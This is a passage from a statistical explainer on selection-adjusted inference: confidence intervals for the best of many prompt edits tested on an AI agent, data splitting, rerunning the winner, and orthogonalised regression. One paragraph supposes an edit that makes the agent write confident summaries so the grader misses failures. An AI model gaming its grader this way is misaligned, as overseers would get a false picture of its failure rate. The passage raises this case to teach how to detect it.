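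Each extra edit needs its own runs, though. If the team has 40,000 runs and spreads them over 1,000 edits instead of 100, each edit gets 40 runs instead of 400, and the Bonferroni half-width rises from 8.7 to 32 points. Most of the increase comes from having fewer runs per edit, which would widen even the unadjusted interval by a factor of 3.2. The larger correction widens it by another 17%.

Padding the list with edits that nobody expects to work widens every interval. With a Bonferroni correction, the interval around an estimate of 10 points excludes zero in a search of up to 789 edits, but not in a larger one. A team can leave out hopeless edits before it collects any data. It can also divide the 5% error allowance unequally, because the Bonferroni argument only needs the shares to add up to 5%. If the team suspects edit 37, it can give that edit 2.5% and split the other 2.5% among the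 remaining 99. The interval for edit 37 then has a half-width of 5.6 points instead of 8.7, and the half-widths for the others rise only to 9.1. The team has to fix these shares before it sees the results.

The team also has to count every edit it tried, including the ones it left out of the write-up. If it tests 1,000 edits that have no effect but corrects for only 100, the winner's interval contains the true effect in 78% of studies.

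## How do conditional intervals and fresh runs allow for the choice?

A conditional interval for edit X depends on how close the runner-up's estimate is to X's, unlike a Bonferroni interval. The team calculates it from how X's estimate would vary across only those repetitions of the study in which X came out strongest.

### Deriving the interval

Suppose X's true effect is μ. Over all repetitions, X's estimate follows a bell curve centred on μ, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the other 99 estimates are held at their observed values, X is selected exactly when its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, which is 9 points in case A. The estimates are independent, so fixing the other 99 leaves X's curve unchanged. Keeping only the repetitions in which X is selected cuts off the part of the curve below 9, and the rest is scaled up so that the probabilities again add to 1. The result is a truncated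 normal distribution.

Write *r* for the runner-up's estimate and Q(*z*) for the chance that a standard bell-curve draw exceeds *z*. Among the studies that X wins, the chance that its estimate is 10 points or more is

Q((10 − μ)/2.5) / Q((*r* − μ)/2.5).

The team doesn't know μ, so it calculates the conditional chance of an estimate of at least 10 for every possible value of μ. The 95% interval leaves out values for which this chance is below 2.5%, because 10 would be surprisingly high, or above 97.5%, because 10 would be surprisingly low. The interval runs from −13.3 to 14.4 points in case A and from 4.1 to 14.9 in case B.

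The value of μ that makes the chance 50% is a corrected estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Andrews and colleagues develop estimates of this kind. X's corrected effect is 6.4 points in case A and 9.9 in case B.

The two cases differ because a useless edit (μ = 0) passes 5 points far more often than it passes 9. Its estimate reaches 10 points in only about 3 studies out of 100,000, so an estimate of 10 would normally be strong evidence that X works. But it reaches 9 points in only about 16 out of 100,000. Among studies where a useless edit beats a runner-up at 9, its estimate is therefore 10 or more 20% of the time, and the team cannot rule out zero. In case B, the edit only had to pass 5 points, which a useless edit does in about 2,275 studies out of 100,000. Only 0.14% of those studies also reach 10, so the team can rule out zero.

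The same reasoning applies to harmful edits, which is why the interval in case A extends so far below zero. An edit that really raised failures by 10 points would almost never beat a rival with an estimated reduction of 9, but in the rare studies where it did, its own estimated reduction would reach 10 about 4% of the time. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) explains that once a researcher conditions on selection, crossing the boundary is expected and so is no longer evidence of a large effect. The only evidence left is how far past the boundary the estimate landed, which is 1 point in case A.

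| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional 95% interval for X |
|---|---|
| 9.75 points | −82 to 12.6 |
| 9 points (case A) | −13.3 to 14.4 |
| 8 points | −2.0 to 14.8 |
| 7 points | 1.6 to 14.9 |
| 5 points (case B) | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| 0 points | 5.1 to 14.9 |

The bottom row is the same as the unadjusted interval. In the top row, the runner-up had one more failure than X in 400 runs, and the interval includes impossible effects, since no edit can raise a 50% failure rate by more than 50 points. When the lead is small, the distance from the runner-up's estimate down to the lower end of the interval is roughly 3.7 × 2.5² divided by the lead, so halving the lead doubles the distance. Very small leads are common enough to make the interval's average length infinite, a result that Neufeld and colleagues credit to Kivaranovic and Leeb. The long intervals also rely on the bell curve about nine standard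 errors from its centre, where it is unreliable for 400 yes-or-no outcomes.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* shows that the conditional test compares the smallest p-value with the significance level times the next smallest. If the other 99 edits all have no effect, the smallest of their p-values averages 1/100, so the threshold for X is on average the same as Bonferroni's. The conditional test can do better than Bonferroni only if some of the other edits tend to have larger p-values than chance alone would produce, as they do when an edit makes the failure more common. If the runner-up works, its small p-value makes the threshold for X stricter.

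The derivation held all the other estimates fixed, although it only needed to condition on X having won. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, compare the two approaches. Conditioning only on X's win makes the calculation depend on the unknown true effects of the other 99 edits. In their earlier experiments, this approach shortened the intervals by only 5–10%, took much more computing and was more sensitive to numerical error. Fixing the other estimates preserves coverage, because an interval with the right coverage for every set of their values also has it on average.

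### From regression to picking the top feature

Neufeld and colleagues trace this approach back to at least 1973, but most current work builds on a 2016 paper by Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor. Lee and colleagues studied the lasso, a regression method that selects features by setting many coefficients to zero. They showed that a selection, together with the signs of the selected coefficients, is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities in the data. For any one coefficient, the list reduces to a lower and an upper limit on its estimate. If X is selected because it has the strongest estimated effect of 100 edits, the list has 99 inequalities, one for each other edit, and the one for the runner-up sets the limit on X's estimate.

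Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani (2018), in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, point out that conditioning on the signs of the coefficients wastes information if the researcher never used them to choose a question. Conditioning on more leaves less information for the interval, which makes it wider.

The 2016 method also handles correlated estimates. Suppose the team had estimated the 50% baseline from another 400 runs, so that each effect has a standard error of 3.5 points and any two effects have a correlation of 0.5. The team would then hold fixed only the part of the runner-up's estimate that is independent of X's. This part equals the runner-up's estimate minus half of X's, or 9 − 5 = 4 points in case A. X wins if its estimate exceeds 4 points plus half that estimate, so the cutoff is 8 points instead of 9. The interval becomes −13.5 to 16.5 points.

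*Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening* (Lee and Taylor, 2014) covers the procedure closest to a search for the strongest cause. Marginal screening ranks features by the absolute value of their correlation with the outcome and keeps the top few. Keeping only one is the same as reporting the strongest. In a simulation with 20 observations and 200 features, of which two mattered, Lee and Taylor kept the top two and computed 90% intervals. The unadjusted intervals could fall far short of 90% coverage even when the real coefficients were five times the noise, and came close only at ten times. The conditional intervals had 90% coverage throughout. The theory assumes normal noise of known size, but the intervals also held up in simulations built from the records of 442 diabetes patients, where the noise was not normal and its size had to be estimated.

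Fithian, Sun and Taylor generalised the argument beyond particular selection methods. García Rasines and Young describe this view as treating the data as if they arrive in two stages, first only whether X comes out strongest and then everything else. The decision to report X uses only the first stage, so an interval that uses only the second stage is free of selection bias.

A conditional interval requires a selection rule that the team can write down. If the team picked the largest effect that also seemed easy to explain, the cutoff at the runner-up's estimate would be wrong, and probably nobody could work out the right one.

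### Limiting the damage in close races

The hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues combines conditional and simultaneous intervals. The team first computes simultaneous intervals with a small error rate, say 0.5%. With 100 edits, X's simultaneous interval runs from about −0.1 to 20.1 points. The team then repeats the conditional calculation, also conditioning on X's true effect lying inside that interval. This excludes values outside it, so the hybrid interval can never be longer than the simultaneous one. The second step uses a 4.52% error rate instead of 5% to keep the overall error rate within 5% (0.995 × 0.9548 = 0.95).

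| Interval for X | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 5.1 to 14.9 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 to 18.7 | 1.3 to 18.7 |
| Conditional | −13.3 to 14.4 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Hybrid | −0.1 to 14.5 | 3.9 to 15.0 |

In case A the hybrid interval is about half as long as the conditional one, and shorter than Bonferroni's. But it barely includes zero, while Bonferroni's excludes it, so a team that mainly wants to show that X has some effect would do better with Bonferroni here. In case B the hybrid interval is slightly longer than the conditional one. Zrnic and Fithian note that the hybrid can't match the unadjusted interval even when the winner is far ahead, because its first step uses part of the error rate.

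The hybrid also has only unconditional coverage, so, as Perry and colleagues point out, its errors may be concentrated in the studies that pick a poor edit. Andrews and colleagues still recommend it unless a researcher specifically needs conditional coverage. One of their applications shows how large the drawback of conditional coverage can be. In each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, they picked the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families appeared to have the best prospects, and estimated the gain in adult income rank over the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived.

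| Method | Average estimated gain (percentile points) | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Simulation results for hybrid intervals are mixed. Perry and colleagues found them narrower on average than locally simultaneous intervals in every setting they tried, while Berman and colleagues found hybrid intervals stable but too conservative.

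### Choosing the winner partly at random

Conditional intervals become so long because the selection rule has a sharp cutoff. Against a rival at 9 points, an edit at 9.1 always wins and an edit at 8.9 always loses. If the team instead adds a little randomness to the choice, an edit slightly behind can still win. X's win then reveals less about its estimate, which leaves more information for computing the interval.

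Bakshi and colleagues do this with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. The chance of picking an edit is proportional to exp(estimate/*T*), where the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. The researcher limits how far the selected estimate may fall below the highest one on average, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. With a limit of one standard deviation and 100 candidates, *T* is the standard deviation divided by ln(100), which is about 4.6. Suppose the 100 estimates in the running example have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so *T* is 0.76. The odds of picking X over the runner-up are then e^(1/0.76), or about 3.7 to 1, in case A and about 720 to 1 in case B.

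The team then computes a conditional interval as before, except that it weights each possible estimate by the probability that the draw would have picked X, rather than discarding every estimate below the runner-up's. The formula gives that probability directly, so the team doesn't have to derive a new list of inequalities.

Bakshi and colleagues compared the method with plain conditional intervals in four simulations that each selected the top three candidates instead of a single winner. The true scores of the third- and fourth-best candidates differed by 0.3 or 2 standard errors. The table shows how much longer the plain conditional intervals were than the randomised ones.

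| Type of data | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 20 candidates | 452.5% longer | 98.9% longer |
| Yes-or-no outcomes, 10 candidates | 70.3% longer | 18.5% longer |
| Head-to-head contests, 10 players | 101.5% longer | 29.6% longer |
| Importance of 10 features in a prediction | 254.0% longer | 133.5% longer |

The gain was smallest in the yes-or-no simulation, which had 100 subjects per candidate and most resembles a count of failed runs. In the normal simulation, one useless candidate had a far noisier estimate than most of the others, and plain conditional intervals were about five and a half times as long when the gap was small. The selected candidates scored nearly as well as the actual top three in all four simulations. The randomised intervals were also at least as short as those from Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction, which offers only unconditional coverage.

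The drawback is that the team has to accept the result of the draw. In case A, it would report the runner-up instead of X roughly one time in five. If it repeated the draw until X came up, the guarantee would no longer hold. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern that two researchers with the same data can end up studying different variables when they use an older method that adds noise to the data before selection.

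### Keeping some of the data unused

A simpler way to leave information for the interval is data splitting, which hides some of the data during the search. The team picks the winner using 200 of each edit's 400 runs and computes an ordinary interval for it from the other 200. The interval needs no correction because the second half played no part in the choice. The team can choose however it likes, including by reading transcripts and changing its mind, as long as it looks only at the first half.

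But with half the runs, both the choice and the estimate are noisier. With 200 runs the standard error is 3.5 points, so the interval extends 6.9 points on either side of the estimate instead of 4.9. If true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, then under Hu and Tang's model the winner's average true effect is 10.2 points when the team chooses with 200 runs per edit, compared with 11.2 when it uses all 400. The loss was larger in simulations based on the JOBSTART job-training trial, where Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site with half the data cut the average effect of the chosen site by more than 25%.

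Sometimes the team can't split the runs because it has only an estimate and standard error for each edit, taken from someone else's report. It can then use thinning, which creates two independent estimates from one. For each edit, the team draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as the estimate's standard error. It adds this number to the edit's estimate and uses the resulting scores to pick the winner. It then subtracts the winner's random number from the winner's original estimate and computes an interval from the result. Each of the two new estimates has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as if the team had split the runs in half.

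Thinning a normally distributed estimate requires a known standard error. Neufeld and colleagues list other kinds of data that researchers can thin, including binomial counts. If a team knows only that an edit failed in 160 of 400 runs, it can simulate drawing 200 of the 400 runs at random and counting the failures among them. Thinning a single yes-or-no outcome is impossible. Fission, a method from Leiner, Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas, allows the two pieces to be dependent. The researcher chooses with one piece and then bases inference on the distribution of the other given the first. Researchers have applied fission to yes-or-no data, but the second step can be very difficult, and standard software cannot do it.

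Splitting and thinning both discard any information left in the first piece after the choice. In case B, for example, even a rough look at the data would usually rank X first, so most of the information in the first half would go unused. Fithian, Sun and Taylor's data carving uses that information by making the choice with one part and then computing the interval from all the data, conditional on that choice. They showed that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, though Neufeld and colleagues warn that the calculations are hard and that software is generally not available.

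### Running the winner again

A safety team can easily generate more data, which an economist analysing a finished trial usually can't do. After using all 400 runs per edit to choose X, the team can run the agent another 400 times with X alone. The ordinary interval from these fresh runs needs no correction for selection, because the team chose X before generating them. This holds regardless of how many edits the team tried, how close the runner-up came, or whether anyone could write down the selection rule.

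The search has already used 40,000 runs, so 400 more add only 1%. Splitting is wasteful because it reserves 200 runs for every edit, and the 19,800 reserved for the losers contribute nothing to X's interval. Even a team limited to 40,000 runs should make the search slightly smaller and use the remaining runs to retest the winner. The table again assumes that the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points.

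| Plan | Total runs | Winner's average true effect | Half-width of its interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each edit's 400 runs in half | 40,000 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| 396 runs per edit, then 400 fresh runs | 40,000 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 400 runs per edit, then 400 fresh runs | 40,400 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 400 runs per edit, then 1,600 fresh runs | 41,600 | 11.2 | 2.4 |

Suppose the 400 fresh runs give X an estimated effect of 7 points. The interval is then 2.1 to 11.9, and the team should report 7 points as X's effect. The winner's curse predicts some decline, so the drop from 10 does not mean that the result failed to replicate.

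Averaging the two estimates to get 8.5 would bring back half of the bias, even though it uses more of the data. If none of the 100 edits had any effect, an ordinary 95% interval from the pooled 800 runs would contain zero only about 60% of the time. A team that wants to use both sets of runs needs a method such as data carving.

The guarantee also depends on the team reporting whatever the fresh runs show. If they show a weak effect for X and the team moves on to the runner-up, it has started another search. The same is true if it gives fresh runs to the top five edits and reports only the strongest. A Bonferroni correction for those five gives a half-width of 6.4 points, compared with 8.7 for all 100. In case A it would make sense to rerun both X and the runner-up, since the original data hardly distinguish them.

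### What fresh runs on the same prompts leave untested

Fresh runs remove the luck that came from sampling the model a limited number of times. They keep the rest of the search the same, including the task, the surrounding prompt and the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run failed).

The best site in the JOBSTART trial, in San Jose, had also produced large gains in a separate randomised trial of training for single mothers, which was the equivalent of fresh runs. Yet the later attempt to copy the programme failed even at the four sites that followed it closely, where the estimated effect was −$1,556, though very uncertain. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the San Jose centre's connections with local employers may have played a part. The effect could have been real in San Jose without being an effect of the programme in general.

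A prompt edit can also work for reasons specific to one task. Suppose each edit's effect is the sum of a general part, with a standard deviation of 3 points across edits, and a task-specific part, with a standard deviation of 4. Together they give the standard deviation of 5 used above. If both parts follow bell curves, the best of 100 edits has an average true effect of 11.2 points on the task used in the search, and fresh runs on that task will confirm it. On a new task, its effect would average 9/25 of that, or 4.0 points. The search tends to select edits that happen to suit its task, as well as lucky ones, and more runs on the same task cannot separate the general part from the specific one. The selected edit may also depend on the rest of the prompt, since deleting a sentence may help only when a certain other sentence is present. To support a claim about the agent's failures in general,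 the team would have to do its fresh runs on tasks and prompts that it did not use in the search.

A faulty grader is harder to notice. Suppose X has no effect on how often the agent fails, but makes it end each run with a confident summary that leads the grader to miss one failure in five. The recorded failure rate falls from 50% to 40%, so X appears to have a 10-point effect, and it will appear to have an effect in every set of fresh runs scored by the same grader. Searching over many edits makes this error more likely, because an edit that fools the grader ranks as highly as one that works. Someone could catch the error by checking a random sample of runs by hand, including runs that the grader passed, without knowing which ones used the edit.

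## How does an orthogonal, interest-respecting transformation avoid adjusting for selection?

A team that only has logs of past runs must separate the effects of candidate causes that occur together. Testing each edit in its own runs avoids this problem. Suppose the team has 400 logged runs, each with a score for how badly it went. Half the runs had long prompts and half had many tools, and the two features matched in 300 runs (long with many, or short with few). Suppose a long prompt adds 1 point to the score and having many tools adds 2. Of the 200 runs with long prompts, 150 also had many tools, compared with 50 of the 200 with short prompts. Comparing long prompts with short ones therefore gives an average difference of 1 + 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2 points, twice the true effect of a long prompt.

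Putting both features into one regression brings the average estimate back to 1. But the logs may record 2,000 features, and with only 400 runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the scores perfectly. The team has to leave out most features, and usually uses the data to choose which. Whenever the number of tools happens to look unimportant and is dropped, the estimate for prompt length shifts from around 1 to around 2. Berk and colleagues' simultaneous intervals account for this selection of controls, but they can be very wide. Battey and Reid's method avoids choosing controls.

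### Orthogonal parameters

The method builds on an idea that David Cox and Nancy Reid developed in *Parameter Orthogonality and Approximate Conditional Inference* (1987). They considered models with one interest parameter, ψ, and one or more nuisance parameters, λ. The log-likelihood, ℓ(ψ, λ), is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. The parameters ψ and λ are orthogonal if the mixed derivative ∂²ℓ/∂ψ∂λ averages zero over repetitions of the study. (With its sign reversed, this average is an entry in a table called the Fisher information matrix.)

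The mixed derivative measures how far a change in λ shifts the best-fitting value of ψ. If it averages zero, a small error in λ hardly affects the estimate of ψ. According to Battey (2022), in *Inducement of population sparsity*, an error in λ of the usual size, about 1/√*n* for *n* observations, moves the estimate of ψ by only about 1/*n*. The standard error of ψ is about 1/√*n*, so the shift is negligible in a large study.

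*Likelihood inference in the presence of nuisance parameters*, by Reid and Fraser, gives an example with two independent counts, which could be an agent's tool errors before and after a change to its prompt. The expected counts are λ and ψλ, so ψ is the ratio between them. These parameters are not orthogonal, because someone who overestimates λ will underestimate ψ. They become orthogonal if the researcher replaces λ with the expected total, λ(1 + ψ). This change is interest-respecting because it keeps the interest parameter, ψ, as it was. Such a change may replace the nuisance parameter, λ, with any convenient function of ψ and λ.

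Cox and Reid showed how to find such a replacement by solving a set of differential equations. A solution always exists for a single interest parameter, but with several, orthogonality is generally possible only at particular parameter values. *A note on parameter orthogonality for multi-parameter distributions* (2025) takes up this open problem. A team with 2,000 candidate causes therefore needs 2,000 transformations, each with a different candidate as the interest parameter.

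The choice of nuisance parameter can also protect against a wrong assumption. Battey and Reid (2024), in *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component*, discuss a trial in which one twin from each pair gets a treatment. They write the recovery rates as γψ and γ/ψ, where γ differs from pair to pair, and assume a particular distribution for γ. Even if that distribution is wrong, the estimate of ψ approaches the true value as the number of pairs grows. If they wrote the rates as γθ and γ instead, the same wrong assumption would make the estimate of θ approach a wrong value. But a confidence interval also needs a correct standard error, which orthogonality does not guarantee when the assumed distribution is wrong.

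### Two ways to make columns orthogonal

In a linear regression, two coefficients are orthogonal parameters exactly when their columns of data are orthogonal, which means that multiplying the columns run by run and adding up the products gives zero. Let *x* be the column for prompt length and *w* the column for number of tools. A run is coded +½ in *x* if its prompt is long and −½ otherwise, and +½ in *w* if it has many tools and −½ otherwise, so that each coefficient is the difference in score between the two kinds of run. For any two columns *a* and *b*, let *a*′*b* be the sum of their products. Here *x*′*x* and *w*′*w* are both 100, and *x*′*w* is 50, so these columns are not orthogonal.

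Apart from noise, the scores are 1·*x* + 2·*w*. The team can rewrite this without changing its value as

1·(*x* − ½*w*) + 2.5·*w*.

The new columns are orthogonal, because (*x* − ½*w*)′*w* = 50 − 50 = 0. The coefficient for prompt length is still 1, and only the nuisance coefficient has changed, from 2 to 2.5, which is the raw difference between runs with many tools and runs with few. This transformation is Cox and Reid's construction for a regression.

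The team could also subtract half of *x* from *w*, which gives

2·*x* + 2·(*w* − ½*x*).

These columns are orthogonal too, but the coefficient on *x* is now 2, the misleading raw difference from the start. The team would get a valid interval for the wrong quantity. Battey and Reid (2022), in *On inference in high-dimensional regression*, describe the same problem for any number of features. A simple projection makes every other column exactly orthogonal to *x*, but it isn't interest-respecting.

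### One regression for each candidate

With 2,000 features and 400 runs, the first rewriting also fails. The other 1,999 columns can normally reproduce *x* exactly, so subtracting their contribution from *x* leaves nothing. Battey and Reid therefore use columns that are only nearly orthogonal.

Let *Y* be the column of scores, X the table of all the features, β the list of their coefficients and ε the noise. The model is *Y* = Xβ + ε. Battey and Reid multiply both sides by a matrix A:

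A*Y* = AXβ + Aε.

Each row of the new equation is a mixture of runs. Both sides are mixed in the same way, so every coefficient in β keeps its value and meaning, which makes the transformation interest-respecting. A is chosen to make A*x* as close as possible to orthogonal to the other columns of AX. A*Y* is then regressed on A*x* alone, as an experimenter would do after designing a study with orthogonal columns.

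The estimate depends on A only through a column of weights, *q* = A′A*x*, with one weight per run (A′ is A with its rows and columns swapped). It equals

*q*′*Y* / *q*′*x*.

If another feature has column *w* and coefficient β_w, it biases this estimate by β_w × *q*′*w*/*q*′*x*. Call the ratio *q*′*w*/*q*′*x* the leakage from that feature. The noise contributes a variance of τ × *q*′*q*/(*q*′*x*)², where τ is the noise variance in a single run. Nobody knows which other features matter, so Battey and Reid keep all the leakages small together. They choose *q* to minimise

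[δ *q*′*q* + the sum of (*q*′*w*)² over all the other features] / (*q*′*x*)²,

where δ is a positive number that sets how much weight the noise gets relative to the leakage. Multiplying *q* by a constant changes nothing, so only its direction matters. Write X₋ for the table of features without *x*, and I for the identity matrix. The solution is

*q* ∝ (δI + X₋X₋′)⁻¹*x*.

*q* is proportional to what remains of *x* after a ridge regression on the other features. A ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so the other features can't reproduce *x* completely. Battey and Reid used δ = 1 in their simulations and found that the results hardly depended on δ unless it was extremely close to zero.

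With only the two features from the example and δ = 1, the formula gives *q* ∝ *x* − 0.495*w*. Each of the 100 runs in which prompt length and number of tools disagree gets about three times as much weight as each of the other 300, because those runs separate the two causes. The leakage from the number of tools is 0.0066, so the estimate for prompt length averages 1 + 2 × 0.0066 = 1.013, whereas the raw comparison averages 2. The estimate's standard error is about 15% larger than that of the raw comparison.

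An ordinary regression on both features would do equally well here, but Battey and Reid's formula still works when there are more features than runs. The 95% interval is the unadjusted one, and it doesn't account for the remaining bias.

### What "no adjustment for selection" means

Battey and Reid write that their method, unlike the lasso and its extensions, needs no adjustment for selection. Slides by Reid, Battey and Tang (2021), *Likelihood inference in high dimensions*, summarise it as "no model selection and no adjustment for multiplicity".

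The interval for prompt length needs no adjustment for selection, for two reasons. First, the coefficient is always the one in the equation that contains all 2,000 features, so its meaning doesn't depend on the data. Second, the weights in *q* depend only on the features, not the scores. If the team repeated the study with the same features and new scores, it would use the same weights to estimate the same quantity, so the interval is like the one for edit 37 when the team named that edit in advance.

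The guarantee applies to one coefficient at a time, so it does not cover the case where a team looks through all 2,000 estimates and reports the largest.

### How well the intervals work

The remaining bias depends on *s*, the number of features with real effects, which the method assumes is small. In Battey and Reid's theory, the bias is about *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, or *s*/√*n* when measured in standard errors, so it should shrink as *n* grows.

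One test of the method used real measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples, with simulated outcomes that depended on five of the genes. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median coverage across the coefficients was 94.2% for 95% intervals and 98.7% for 99% intervals. In fully simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, the 99% intervals had a median coverage of about 98%.

The results were much worse when the correlation was only 0.1. The table gives coverage for 99% intervals with 2,450 features, of which five had real effects.

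| Observations | Median coverage | Share of coefficients with coverage above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.801 | 37.7% |
| 144 | 0.886 | 47.8% |
| 324 | 0.892 | 49.2% |
| 576 | 0.922 | 56.1% |
| 900 | 0.951 | 65.5% |

Strongly correlated features gave better coverage, even though they are harder to separate, because their intervals were about three times as long. The leakage was almost the same at both correlations, so the bias it caused mattered less in the longer intervals. With 70 observations and a correlation of 0.1, the typical leakage was about 0.08, and one feature in twenty had a leakage above 0.24. The intervals extended only about 0.33 on either side of the estimate, and the five real effects were each of size 1, so their combined leakage could easily make an interval miss its target.

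Coverage also improved more slowly than the theory suggests. When the number of observations doubled from 35 to 70, the typical leakage and the length of the intervals both fell by about 30%, so the bias stayed about the same relative to the standard error. A rough calculation for weakly correlated features puts the typical bias in these simulations at about 2.1 × (1 − *n*/*p*) standard errors, where *n* is the number of observations and *p* is the number of features. For 900 observations, that implies a median coverage of 0.95, which matches the table. If this is right, coverage improved because 900 is a sizeable fraction of the 2,450 features, and a team that collected ten times as many runs but also recorded ten times as many features would not improve its coverage.

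Battey and Reid call the method less secure when features are nearly uncorrelated and the sample is small. They recommend that users first simulate outcomes from their own table of features to see what coverage to expect. A safety team could do this with little compute, because the simulation needs no new runs of the model.

### Many explanations that fit equally well

Battey and Reid recommend using the intervals alongside a confidence set of models, which Cox and Battey proposed in 2017. The researcher reports every small regression equation that fits the data about as well as a larger one, instead of choosing only one. A 95% confidence set should include the true equation in 95% of repetitions.

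Their example uses the same 71 samples, this time with real outcomes, the production of vitamin B2. They first reduced the 4,088 genes to 22. They then compared each of the roughly 35,400 combinations of up to five of these genes with the equation containing all 22, using an F-test, a standard test of whether leaving features out makes the fit significantly worse. At the 1% level, 34,555 combinations passed. Anyone who had picked a single equation from this set and interpreted its genes would have ignored tens of thousands of others that also passed.

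If an equation is true, its estimate of a gene's coefficient should agree with the interval from the orthogonalised regression, which doesn't depend on any choice of equation. Battey and Reid therefore discarded every equation with at least one coefficient outside its 99.9% interval, which left 773.

They did correct for using several intervals at once, with what they call a Bonferroni-type correction, because the true equation survives only if the intervals for all its genes are right. They assumed five real genes, allowed for some intervals having lower coverage than stated, and included the F-test's 1% error rate. This gave an estimated coverage of 91.9% for the set of 773 equations. An F-test alone with the same coverage would have left 15,084.

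Gene 2564 had the largest estimated coefficient of the 22, at −1.48, with a 99.9% interval from −2.02 to −0.94. Yet it appears in none of the 34 equations at the centre of the set, which are the best supported. The check compares only the coefficients that an equation contains, so it never discards an equation for omitting a gene whose interval excludes zero. A team could also discard equations for such omissions, but it would then rely on more intervals being correct at the same time.

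### A fixed target does not make every test valid

Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025) show in *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models* that using the same data to reduce 4,088 genes to 22 and to test the small equations can fail completely, even though the true equation doesn't depend on the data.

The problem is called post-reduction inference, to distinguish it from cases in which the data determine the question. The reduction only narrows down which features to consider. But it keeps features partly because they happened to fit the noise, so the larger equation fits these particular data too well. The true equation fits poorly by comparison, and the F-test rejects it too often.

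In their simulations, three of 400 features had real effects. They used the lasso to keep at most 15 features and tested all 4,943 equations with up to five of those features at the 5% level. The weak effects in the table are half the standard deviation of the noise, in samples of 100 observations, and the strong effects are equal to it, in samples of 120.

| Use of the data | Coverage, weak effects | Equations kept | Coverage, strong effects | Equations kept |
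|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data for both steps, F-test | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 60% to reduce, 40% to test, F-test | 0.76 | 1,485 | 0.95 | 84 |
| All data for both steps, new test | 0.98 | 3,455 | 0.96 | 402 |

When both steps used the same data, the F-test rejected the true equation almost every time. With a different reduction method, its coverage ranged from 2% to 74% across four settings. Splitting the data worked well for strong effects. For weak effects, the first 60% of the data was often too little to find all three real features, and one of them was lost in 22% of repetitions.

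The new test avoids comparing a small equation with one that the data selected. Instead, it treats the residuals, the parts of the outcomes that an equation does not explain, as an arrow with one coordinate per observation. If the equation is true and the noise follows a bell curve, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. One arrow isn't enough to tell whether all directions are equally likely, so Battey and colleagues add random noise to the outcomes to make two or more independent copies, much as thinning does, and test whether the copies' residuals point in similar directions. If the equation has left out a real feature, that feature shifts all the copies' residuals in the same direction. The test works when a team can't spare data for splitting, but it rejects fewer wrong equations than the split F-test. When effects were strong, it kept nearly five times as many wrong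 equations.

Battey and Reid's intervals for single coefficients don't have this problem, because the weights are chosen without using the outcomes. Even when the target stays fixed, a test or interval has to account for any earlier use of the outcomes.

### Correcting for leakage instead of ignoring it

The debiased lasso (Zhang and Zhang, 2014; van de Geer et al., 2014) is the closest alternative. It also weights the runs so that the other features nearly cancel, but it gets the weights from a lasso regression of *x* on the other features instead of a ridge regression. It then uses another lasso to get initial estimates of the other coefficients, estimates the remaining leakage from them, and subtracts it.

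Its theory requires the extra assumption that the inverse of the Fisher information matrix is mostly zeros. Roughly, this means each feature may be directly related to only a few others. Battey sees this as the main conceptual difference between the methods, because the one she developed with Reid creates the zeros it needs by transforming the data. The lasso also depends on the units of each feature, so users normally rescale all the columns to the same length, which can make the coefficients harder to interpret.

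The comparison is mixed in practice. On the real gene measurements, the debiased lasso's 95% intervals had a median coverage of 99.8% and were about 30% longer than Battey and Reid's. In the artificial data with 70 observations, 2,450 features and a correlation of 0.1, its 99% intervals had a median coverage of 99.9% for features with no effect, compared with 87.0% for Battey and Reid's, and were slightly shorter, even though the data violated the extra assumption. But for features with real effects, which a team hopes to find, Battey and Reid found the debiased lasso's errors more systematic.

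They also say that the debiased lasso, as usually used, requires a correction for the large number of comparisons. This difference comes more from how researchers use the method than from its intervals. Researchers usually test every coefficient and report the significant ones, which requires a correction whichever method produced the intervals.

The debiased lasso is an example of a broader approach based on Neyman orthogonality, which economists have developed. They use the data to choose the controls but make the estimate insensitive to small mistakes in that choice. *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler, 2015) sets out general conditions for this to work.

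Suppose the team estimates the effect of having many tools as 1.8 instead of 2. If it subtracts 1.8*w* from the scores and then compares long prompts with short ones, its estimate for prompt length is too high by 0.2 × 50/100 = 0.1. Now suppose it also removes from *x* the part that *w* predicts, but subtracts 0.6*w* instead of the correct 0.5*w*. The error becomes 0.2 × (50 − 60)/(100 − 30), or about −0.03. The two mistakes multiply, so the resulting error is small if both are small. Even if the team drops the number of tools from its equation for the scores, the error is about −0.29, compared with 1 for the raw comparison.

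The double lasso applies this idea to many controls. It removes from both the outcome and the candidate whatever a lasso can predict from the other features, then regresses what remains of the outcome on what remains of the candidate. In a simulation in the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), the double lasso was approximately unbiased, while the more obvious method of choosing controls with a single lasso and then running an ordinary regression was heavily biased. The textbook adds that Neyman orthogonality holds automatically if researchers assign the treatment at random, independently of everything else. A team that can randomise its edits therefore has much less need for these methods.

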